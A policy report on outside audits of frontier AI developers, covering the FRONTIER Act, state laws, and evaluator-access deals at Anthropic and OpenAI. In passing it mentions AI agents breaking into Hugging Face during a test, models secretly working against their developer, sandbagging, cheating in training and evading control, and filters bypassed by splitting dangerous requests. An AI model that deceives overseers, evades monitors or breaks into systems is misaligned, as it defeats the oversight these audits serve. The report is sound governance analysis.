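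Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish the criteria for IVO status by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the opening date of the auditors' register. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to advise the governor on stronger measures, such as placing IVOs inside frontier companies and having them verify safety frameworks and risk assessments. An IVO placed inside a company might well have routine access, but Newsom asked the agency only whether the idea was feasible and would work.

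New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the amended law will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the law relies on publication and incident reports and does not require audits.

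### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees that day. The bill grew out of a June draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also contained whistleblower protections.

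Congress has not passed the bill. None of the AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Unfinished bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Trahan is already rewriting the bill for the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, and may go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI with few people involved.

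The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state could probably still register auditors, since that puts no duty on developers, but it could not require developers to give them access. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, under a summary Trahan released on 19 November, state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so the rest of this section describes the July text.

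### Following the framework and having a good one

The U.S. House bill provides for two kinds of outside check. Under section 4(c), a "large" frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit whether the developer follows its own framework. To count as large, a developer must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years.

A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also hire an IVO under section 5. The IVO assesses whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, meaning that they reduce catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures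 more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve weapons assistance, certain harmful acts by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test its biological-weapon filter every six months, and does so on time. A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong, but an IVO could still conclude that six months is too long, because users find new ways around filters much faster than that.

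| | Compliance audit, section 4(c) | IVO assessment, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Main question | Did the developer substantially follow its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Timing | Once a year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | Whatever is "reasonably necessary" | Whatever is "reasonably necessary" |
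| Government licence for the checker | Not required | Required |

Both checkers can see unredacted documents, records and systems and talk to staff as a matter of routine, without having to show grounds for suspicion. But the purpose of each check limits what the checker may see. A compliance auditor checking whether the filter tests took place needs the test records, but would struggle to justify examining the model's weights. An IVO can justify asking for more, because judging whether a safeguard is good enough may require new tests.

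The bill does not specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary". If a developer refuses a request, the US attorney general or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports can sue for a penalty and an injunction. A court would then decide whether the request was reasonably necessary. If the developer loses, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

Developers may impose security rules on both checkers, but the rules for an IVO must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Unlike the clause on compliance audits, this clause does not mention public safety, although the IVO may well read logs that contain advice on making weapons. A developer could argue that such logs are confidential business information, but Congress would do better to add public safety to the IVO clause.

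An IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. A compliance auditor must describe its methods and the nature of what it reviewed, but the bill does not explicitly require it to list what the developer refused to provide. Readers might therefore have to infer from the auditor's description of its methods that it never saw the logs.

The developer hires its IVO, which could make the IVO reluctant to ask awkward questions. To counter this, the Commerce Department's rules must provide for an IVO to lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the failure and recommended adequate fixes that the developer did not carry out, which gives it a good reason to read the logs. Losing the licence is probably the IVO's main risk, because victims of a catastrophe could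 sue it only over death or serious injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence.

### False statements and missing penalties

Before or when it releases a model, a developer must publish a transparency report with the results of its risk assessments. Section 4(e) bans false or misleading statements in this report only if the developer makes them knowingly, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The exemption adds little, because a developer can hardly make a statement in good faith while knowing it is false. The same exemption matters much more in SB 53, which doesn't require that the developer know the statement is false.

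A very large developer faces a stricter rule after each IVO assessment. Within 30 days of receiving the IVO's report, it must send the government a post-assessment report with the main findings. The bill penalises a material misrepresentation or omission in this document, and doesn't say that the developer must have known about it. The ban on false statements by IVOs does include the word "knowingly", so a court might decide that the drafters left it out for developers on purpose. An honest mistake could then cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

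The list of violations that carry this daily penalty includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and which a developer can hardly violate, but omits subsection (l), which requires the developer to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years. This looks like a drafting slip. The list also omits subsection (n), which gives the government access to the unredacted report and supporting materials on request, and this is puzzling too. The attorney general could still seek an injunction, but the penalty would be more useful because a court order cannot bring back logs that the developer has deleted.

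An employee who knows about a discarded test run would also have trouble reporting it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Any member of the public could confidentially report a "critical safety incident", but that term covers events such as stolen model weights, loss of control of a model or actual catastrophic harm, and a discarded run would not qualify. An IVO that knew whom to ask could learn about the run by interviewing the employee.

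### From follow-up checks to emergency orders

Auditors and IVOs have access from the start, so the bill's thresholds mostly determine when someone must report a problem and when the government may act on it.

Under section 5(h), the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may order an extra assessment at any time if it is necessary to reproduce or validate earlier findings, to check that the developer has fixed a problem, or to monitor significant changes in risk, including after an incident or a major change to a model. This threshold is low, since the Under Secretary could order an IVO to repeat a biology test to confirm the result, even without doubting it. Section 5(h) provides for the Commerce Department to act through an assessor, whereas the EU's two gateways allow the Commission to evaluate a model itself.

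Section 5(i) requires an IVO to send the government and the developer a supplemental report if new information, a new capability or a material change to a model leads it to any of these conclusions:

- Its earlier finding that the safeguards were adequate is no longer valid.
- The fixes it recommended would no longer be enough.
- A statement in the developer's post-assessment report is no longer accurate or is materially misleading.

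The IVO has seven days from reaching its conclusion. The bill does not specify how sure the IVO must be. A suspicion is not enough, but the IVO does not have to wait for proof that the developer lied, because the first two conclusions can be true of an honest developer. One weakness is that the seven days begin only when the IVO reaches a conclusion, so an IVO that wants to avoid upsetting its client can keep investigating.

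The developer must respond in writing, and the IVO must then give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. But section 5 does not clearly oblige the developer to carry out the recommended fixes. Whether developers have to do so may depend on the Commerce Department, which could require corrective action in its regulations. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, similarly argues that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools to back them up.

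A higher threshold applies to referrals. If an IVO determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Under section 8, the Secretary may restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present but doesn't require the harm to be close. A model that could help somebody make a weapon two years from now may pose a foreseeable and material risk today. A developer would reply that this reading makes almost any catastrophic risk imminent, so the word "imminent" would add nothing. The bill also treats imminent risk as something more than inadequate safeguards. Requiring the harm to be close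 fits the word "imminent" better, but the literal reading fits the definition better, so Congress should state how soon the harm must be likely.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination that the model presents such a risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of that request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this term, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a much lower standard than clear and convincing evidence.

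A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and during that time a court can review it only on constitutional grounds. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and the facts behind it. A final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. A court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Disobeying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience is a crime.

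The provisional order probably rests on weaker evidence than any other measure in this bill that can stop a model. Its 45-day limit makes that easier to defend, because a temporary restriction burdens a developer far less than a permanent one. The Secretary can issue another provisional order against the same activity only on materially different facts.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set a different trigger. Companies would report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the bill might not cover that incident. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no such exclusion.

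### A certified result that a later test contradicts

Suppose a very large developer tests its biological-weapon filter on 1,000 dangerous requests before releasing a model on 1 March. The filter blocks 980 (98%), above the 95% that the developer's framework requires. The developer publishes this result. Its IVO reads the logs, finds the safeguards adequate and certifies that its own report is accurate. The developer repeats the 98% figure in its post-assessment report.

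On 1 June, university researchers announce that the filter blocked only 600 of 1,000 requests when they split each one into several harmless-looking questions. The IVO can investigate at once because it already has access. It runs both tests and finds that the filter blocks 98% of the developer's requests and 61% of the researchers'. On 10 June it concludes that its finding of adequacy is no longer valid.

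The IVO must therefore send its supplemental report by 17 June. If the developer receives it that day, it has until 24 June to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has until 1 July to judge whether that is adequate. The developer must send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary by 8 July. This timetable works well if the developer fixes the filter in the first week, but if it does nothing, the public may still be using a model with a weak filter four weeks after the IVO found the problem.

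The developer has probably not broken the rule on false statements, because the filter did block 98% of its test requests and the developer did not know about the weakness. The wording of its post-assessment report matters more. If the report says "The filter blocked 98% of our test requests", the statement is still accurate, though a reader could find it misleading. If it says "The filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests", the statement is now wrong, and the developer might face a penalty under the stricter rule for that report, especially if it leaves the statement uncorrected.

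If the IVO also decides on 10 June that the weakness poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Secretary by 13 June. The Secretary's order can be limited to particular uses, or to the period when a specified safeguard is missing, so it could suspend only advanced biology answers until the filter passes the harder test. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 15 June and the developer asks for a hearing on 25 June, the last possible day, the decision is due by 25 July. The order expires on 30 July, which leaves the Secretary five days after the decision deadline to issue a final order.

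If the IVO found a log from February showing that the developer ran the harder test itself, saw the filter fail and left the result out, the developer would have knowingly given a false impression. The university's result alone could not show that the developer knew, since an honest developer might have missed the same weakness. If a court treated each day from 1 March to 10 June as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $100 million.

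A developer with revenue of $2 billion would not need an IVO, and section 5(h) would not apply to it. Its annual auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, which required 95% on the developer's own test, and would find that it had. The failed university test would not be a critical safety incident. Unless the framework required a response to outside tests, the developer would have no clear duty under the bill to tell anyone or to improve the filter. Congress could close this gap by letting the Under Secretary order an assessment of any large developer after a credible conflicting test.

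### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under this draft, evaluators would need no government licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

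Without licensing, more organisations could evaluate models, which would help while there are few experienced evaluators. The university researchers in the example might qualify. But an unlicensed evaluator that overlooks a serious weakness risks only its reputation, while an IVO under the FRONTIER Act could lose its licence. A developer that can choose among many evaluators may also prefer one that asks for little.

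The two bills also differ on when a judge becomes involved. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act on a preliminary determination, and the developer may have to wait up to 45 days before asking a court to review the decision. Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a judge before acting, which would better protect developers against an official with a grudge or a weak case.

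Going to court need not be slow, because American courts can issue temporary orders within days or even hours when the danger is urgent. Getting evidence is harder. In the example, the government could bring the IVO's two test results to court on 10 June. If no evaluator had been able to examine the filter beforehand, the government might have only the university's announcement and the developer's denial. Requiring the government to prove the danger in court is therefore reasonable only if somebody has had routine access long before the emergency.

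## How far a checker may go

A checker that notices 40 runs missing from a biology test has good reason to ask for that test's logs, but not yet to copy the model's weights or read the chief executive's messages. Those steps cost more and carry more risk, so they need stronger grounds, just as the $40 million inspection in the earlier calculation needed a much higher chance of a misstatement than the $2 million records check. If meeting one threshold gave a checker access to everything, judges and regulators would set that threshold very high, and a checker might never get to read even the logs.

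### Limits on a search

A record is relevant if it could change the checker's conclusion about the doubtful claim. Messages in which graders discussed a discarded run are relevant to a claim about that test, even though nobody would file them as test records. A broader claim makes more records relevant. If a developer certifies only that its model succeeded in 12 of 200 attempts, the checker needs the logs of that test. If it certifies that the model cannot help anyone make a weapon, its other biology tests are relevant as well.

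The checker should then take the least intrusive step that could settle the doubt. A written question takes almost no effort, but a developer that has hidden a result can hide it again in its answer, so asking more questions would not help.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. That works when the checker has a specific question, but it works badly for routine access because nobody knows in advance which record will contain something unexpected. For example, before Anthropic found the gap in its biological-weapon filters, it could easily have argued that a reviewer of the filters did not need contractors' traffic records. A rule for routine checks should instead specify the types of record and the size of the sample.

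Precautions should depend on how dangerous the material is. A developer can email a list of start and end times, but a transcript in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen should stay on the developer's premises.

The checker should also write down, before looking, which results would end the inquiry and which would justify another step. Otherwise a hostile checker can keep going until it finds something embarrassing, and a timid one can stop as soon as the developer gets annoyed. If a checker reading biology transcripts finds the model attacking a server, it should report this as a new trigger with its own scope, not extend the biology inquiry to cover hacking.

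### From the test logs to a new test

Suppose a developer certifies, based on 60 sessions in which biologists used its model, that the model cannot give material help with a biological weapon. The model gave such help in two of the sessions, or about 3%, and the developer's framework allows up to 5%. A former employee then tells the checker that graders discarded sessions in which the model did well.

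The checker first asks how many sessions the developer discarded and why. The developer replies that it discarded 12 because the software crashed. The developer is now committed to an account that the checker can compare with the records, although the reply cannot settle the allegation.

Next, the checker asks for the start and end times of all 72 sessions. Nine of the discarded sessions ended within a minute, which fits a crash, but three lasted the full two hours. The checker now has a reason to read those three transcripts.

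If the model was no use in any of them, the rate is 2 out of 63, still about 3%, and the inquiry ends. If it gave material help in two, the rate is 4 out of 63, or just over 6%, and the certificate is wrong by the developer's own standard. The checker can then interview the graders, because any penalty may depend on whether they hid the sessions or misfiled them.

If the model helped in one of the three, the rate is 3 out of 63, or 4.8%. That is within the limit, but one more success would have pushed the rate over it. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessors focusing their repeat tests on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, so this test would be a good one to repeat. To do that properly, the checker would need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules.

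The transcripts might also suggest that the test's two hours were too short, since somebody making a weapon would have weeks. Records of the old test can't settle that, so the checker has grounds to design a longer one. The checker would need to use the model with its filters switched off, because the certificate is about what the model can do. It would need the weights only if it had signs that the model was deliberately doing badly and could not investigate them from the model's answers.

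### Confirming the developer's work or testing independently

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which an assessor examines how the developer reached its conclusion, from robustness assessment, in which the assessor applies its own methods. Reading the discarded transcripts and repeating the sessions count as confirmation, while running the longer test or trying to get past the model's filters counts as robustness assessment. Outside experts can also supplement a developer's own team, but then they are helping to produce the safety file rather than to check it.

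A checker needs to know which kind of work would resolve its doubt. An independent test may show that a model is dangerous without showing whether the developer reported its own test honestly. Confirmation may establish that the report was honest, but it can miss a danger that the developer's test could not detect. The forum also warns that reviewers of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when a test runs. It adds that documents describe how a safeguard should work, not necessarily how it does, and the contractor gap was a problem of this kind.

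### Four levels of assurance

In their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves, much as accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. At the lower levels, auditors take more of the company's information on trust and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

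AAL-1 was the best existing practice when Brundage and colleagues published their paper, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. An AAL-1 auditor reviewing the biological-weapon certificate could probably spot a weak test or a conclusion that the results do not support. The auditor might also find the 12 discarded sessions, but only if the developer's records mentioned them.

AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor at this level sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. The auditor would be more likely to find that some users' conversations bypass a filter, because it would look at how the company runs the filter as well as how the model behaves.

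AAL-3 and AAL-4 require methods that do not yet exist. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out material deception, including a complete set of forged logs. Until then, a checker that finds nothing wrong can report what it examined but cannot guarantee that the developer was honest.

An audit's depth matters, but so does how long its conclusions stay valid. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those assumptions stop being true. They recommend periodic deep assessments of slow-changing things such as safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly. A checker might learn a lot about a company's culture from a week of interviews, but a filter setting could change the day after the checker leaves.

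### An audit as good as its weakest part

An auditor can have deep access and still see altered evidence. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a protocol that grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three kinds of independence. They designed it for AI agents, including those that work as auditors.

Principal independence depends on who controls the auditor. A company reviewing itself scores 0, an outside firm that the company pays scores 2, and an auditor that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights, scores 3. Substrate independence depends on whether the auditor shares technology with the system it is checking. If both use the same AI model, both may miss the same fault. Evidence independence depends on who could have changed the records without anyone noticing. Logs that the developer controls score 1, or 2 if an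 outside witness would expose later tampering. Logs that the developer could not have fabricated score 3.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, if a developer pays an outside firm whose staff read the important transcripts themselves, but the transcripts come from the developer's own servers, the grades are 2, 3 and 1, so the audit gets 1. Securing the logs would raise the overall grade, but hiring a more independent firm would not. An audit with grades of 1, 1 and 1 would also get 1, so readers need to see all three grades.

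Genuine records can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state, for each important record, whether the recording finished, which population it came from, and what the person collecting it excluded and why. A developer could hand over 60 authentic biology transcripts and still mislead a checker that did not know there had been 72 sessions.

### What Anthropic gave METR

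On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

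METR's terms are the best Anthropic offers. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier, so it has less access and less freedom to publish than METR. Anthropic said it would consider expanding both after the review.

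### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor has its own subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview |
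| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards success | Covers only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception | May not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inside of the model | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |

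Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its visit will last six weeks, and a longer one is planned for early 2027. None of the four organizations is assessing claims about biological weapons.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes these terms and welcomes the agreements, but points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

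In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that interviews with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

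Von Arx is right that these terms give much less access than an employee has, but a narrow scope is not always a fault. Apollo does not need every Slack message to test whether a monitor works, though it might need some to learn whether staff ignored the monitor's warnings.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems first. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker could use, such as a way round a filter. It makes much less sense for a finding that the developer discarded test sessions, because keeping that quiet cannot make the public safer.

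### When a new doubt arises

METR chooses its own priorities within the agreed run, which is OpenAI's largest training run. If METR found a model cheating there and suspected that an earlier run caused it, it would need OpenAI's agreement to examine the earlier run. Similarly, if the person who could explain a strange result was not on OpenAI's list, Apollo would have to ask for access to them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for scoping and for resolving disputes.

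METR's team at Anthropic has broad enough access to investigate most doubts without asking permission. The main exception is model architecture. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic may share it after internal approval if the stakes justify doing so. Anthropic therefore decides whether METR may see the information they are most likely to disagree about.

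Negotiating every extension takes time. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, recalled hearing outside auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust their scope as issues emerge. A contract could allow this without giving auditors unlimited access. For example, a checker that found an unexplained discrepancy in a sample of biology logs could read the rest of that test's logs without further permission, but would need the developer's agreement or an outside decision to examine a different subject. The FRONTIER Act would let a court settle what access is "reasonably necessary", but no such law backs the current contracts.

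### Secrets, security and a shortage of evaluators

Developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's study of its research speed, arguing that the details could show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is a serious reason to withhold details from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold them from METR, which saw the evidence before Anthropic redacted it.

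Two ways to protect secrets are on-site review, which the FRONTIER Act would let developers require, and a confidential annex. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted version to the public. At least one reader outside the company should see the annex, so that someone independent can tell whether the public version is fair.

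Some precautions would weaken the check. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion in October included having company staff watch evaluators at work. Few employees would tell an evaluator about a discarded test run with a company observer in the room, and METR has asked for private interviews. Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. That would protect secrets but limit how many companies the few available experts could check. Boero reports that Anthropic's agreement separates the METR team from its colleagues, which seems a better compromise because the rest of METR can keep working with other companies.

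Attackers may also find it easier to steal from a small evaluator than from a large developer. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. If a checker leaves dangerous transcripts on the developer's machines, a breach of the checker's systems will not expose them.

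Technical attestation could reduce the risk further. It is a proof, from secure hardware, that a particular program ran on particular data, whereas the attestations in a safety file are statements by people. A checker could write a program that counts how many conversations bypassed a filter, and the developer could run it and return only the count and the proof, so nobody outside the developer would read the conversations. The checker would still have to know that the data included the contractors' conversations, and the method cannot recover logs that the developer never kept.

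The shortage of evaluators is harder to overcome. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. However, training experts takes time.

AI agents can read far more logs than people can. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied on them heavily, while acknowledging that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones reports. Using more agents may add little. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the number of independent opinions that *n* reviewers provide as

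*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. If it is 0.5, ten agents are worth about 1.8 independent reviewers, and no number of agents is worth more than two. A checker with few staff would do better to have agents built on different models search the logs, and people read the passages they flag. The shortage is also a reason to keep each inquiry narrow, since a month spent on irrelevant records is a month in which the checker examines nothing else.

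### What to write when a developer refuses access

A developer can withhold evidence from the checker, or let the checker see it but not publish it. Readers need to know which happened, because a checker that didn't see the evidence may be wrong, while one that saw it may be well informed even though readers cannot verify its conclusion.

METR has handled the second problem in several ways. For its exercise with four companies in early 2026, METR stated that it had left out no redacted information that was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Where the redactions did matter, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the table of evidence mentioned earlier.

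Contracts can weaken such statements. METR (2026) listed the access it received for its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Under its newer agreement, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo does have a useful right to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

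When a developer keeps evidence from the checker altogether, the checker should report what it asked for, why it mattered, the developer's reason for refusing and how the refusal limits its conclusion. In the biological-weapon example it could write:

> We asked to read three sessions that the developer left out of its results. Each lasted two hours, so a crash at the start does not explain their exclusion. The developer refused, citing trade secrets, and rejected our offer to read the sessions at its office. If the model gave material help in two of the three, its success rate would exceed the framework's limit, so we cannot confirm the certificate.

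A regulator can tell from this statement exactly which three transcripts to demand. The statement contains no accusation that the developer lied and no information about biology. A checker should secure the right to publish such a statement before starting work, because a developer that has just refused access is unlikely to grant it.

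## Who should set the thresholds

Contracts set most of the thresholds that AI checkers work under today. The developer helps to write the contract, and the evaluator can look only where it allows. Checkers could instead rely on their professional judgement, or on rules from an industry body, a regulator, a legislature or the courts. Different institutions could set the four parts of a threshold: the trigger, the standard of evidence, the permitted scope and who decides.

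The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate. Independence means having no stake in the check's outcome, and consistency means that similar developers would face similar rules.

| Who sets the rule | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Accountability to the public | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, by contract | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Checker, by judgement | High | High | Depends on who pays | Low | Low |
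| Industry or standards body | High | Medium | Low to medium | Low | High |
| Regulator | Medium | Medium | Fairly high | Medium to high | High |
| Legislature | Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Court | Low | Usually low | High | Medium | Medium |

### What the White House accord leaves to developers

Developers know where their records are and can change a contract within days, but they also have the most to lose from a search. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which leaves both choices to the company under assessment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that without uniform rules, evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest.

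The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 does little to change this, although President Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). It neither provides for a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). The companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices themselves.

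Stan lists the dates that the six companies and the government's AI task force agreed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

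Each company chooses its own auditor. The White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), calls the standards "minimum internal standards", and the companies appear to be writing these standards themselves. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so a company could agree on its auditor's access before deciding what standards the auditor should apply.

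Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. So two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The criticism is sound, although Desai's firm sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter rules.

The government could still go further. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify" its recommendations. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

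### Why banks could write their own rules

The International Chamber of Commerce published its first uniform rules for letters of credit in 1933 and has revised them several times. It cannot make law, but banks in most of the world write its rules into their letters of credit.

Bankers could be trusted to set the thresholds partly because they both make and receive payments under letters of credit. A bank that issues a letter one day may claim payment under another bank's letter the next, so it gains little from a rule that makes refusal too easy or too hard. AI developers are always the ones being checked. If they wrote the thresholds together, they would all benefit from setting them high, and the people this endangered would have no say.

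After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). It became the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now certify vehicles and medical devices. Factory owners had reason to be strict with themselves because skimping on inspection put their own factories at risk, whereas an AI developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a pandemic its model helped cause.

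The ICC's UCP 600 sets rules for routine checks but has none on fraud, so judges and American legislators decided how much evidence it takes to stop a payment. An AI standards body could likewise write the routine rules, such as how developers number their test runs and how long they keep the logs. Engineers are better at writing such rules than legislators, and a common format would help every checker. The body should not decide how much suspicion justifies a search, at least while developers dominate it.

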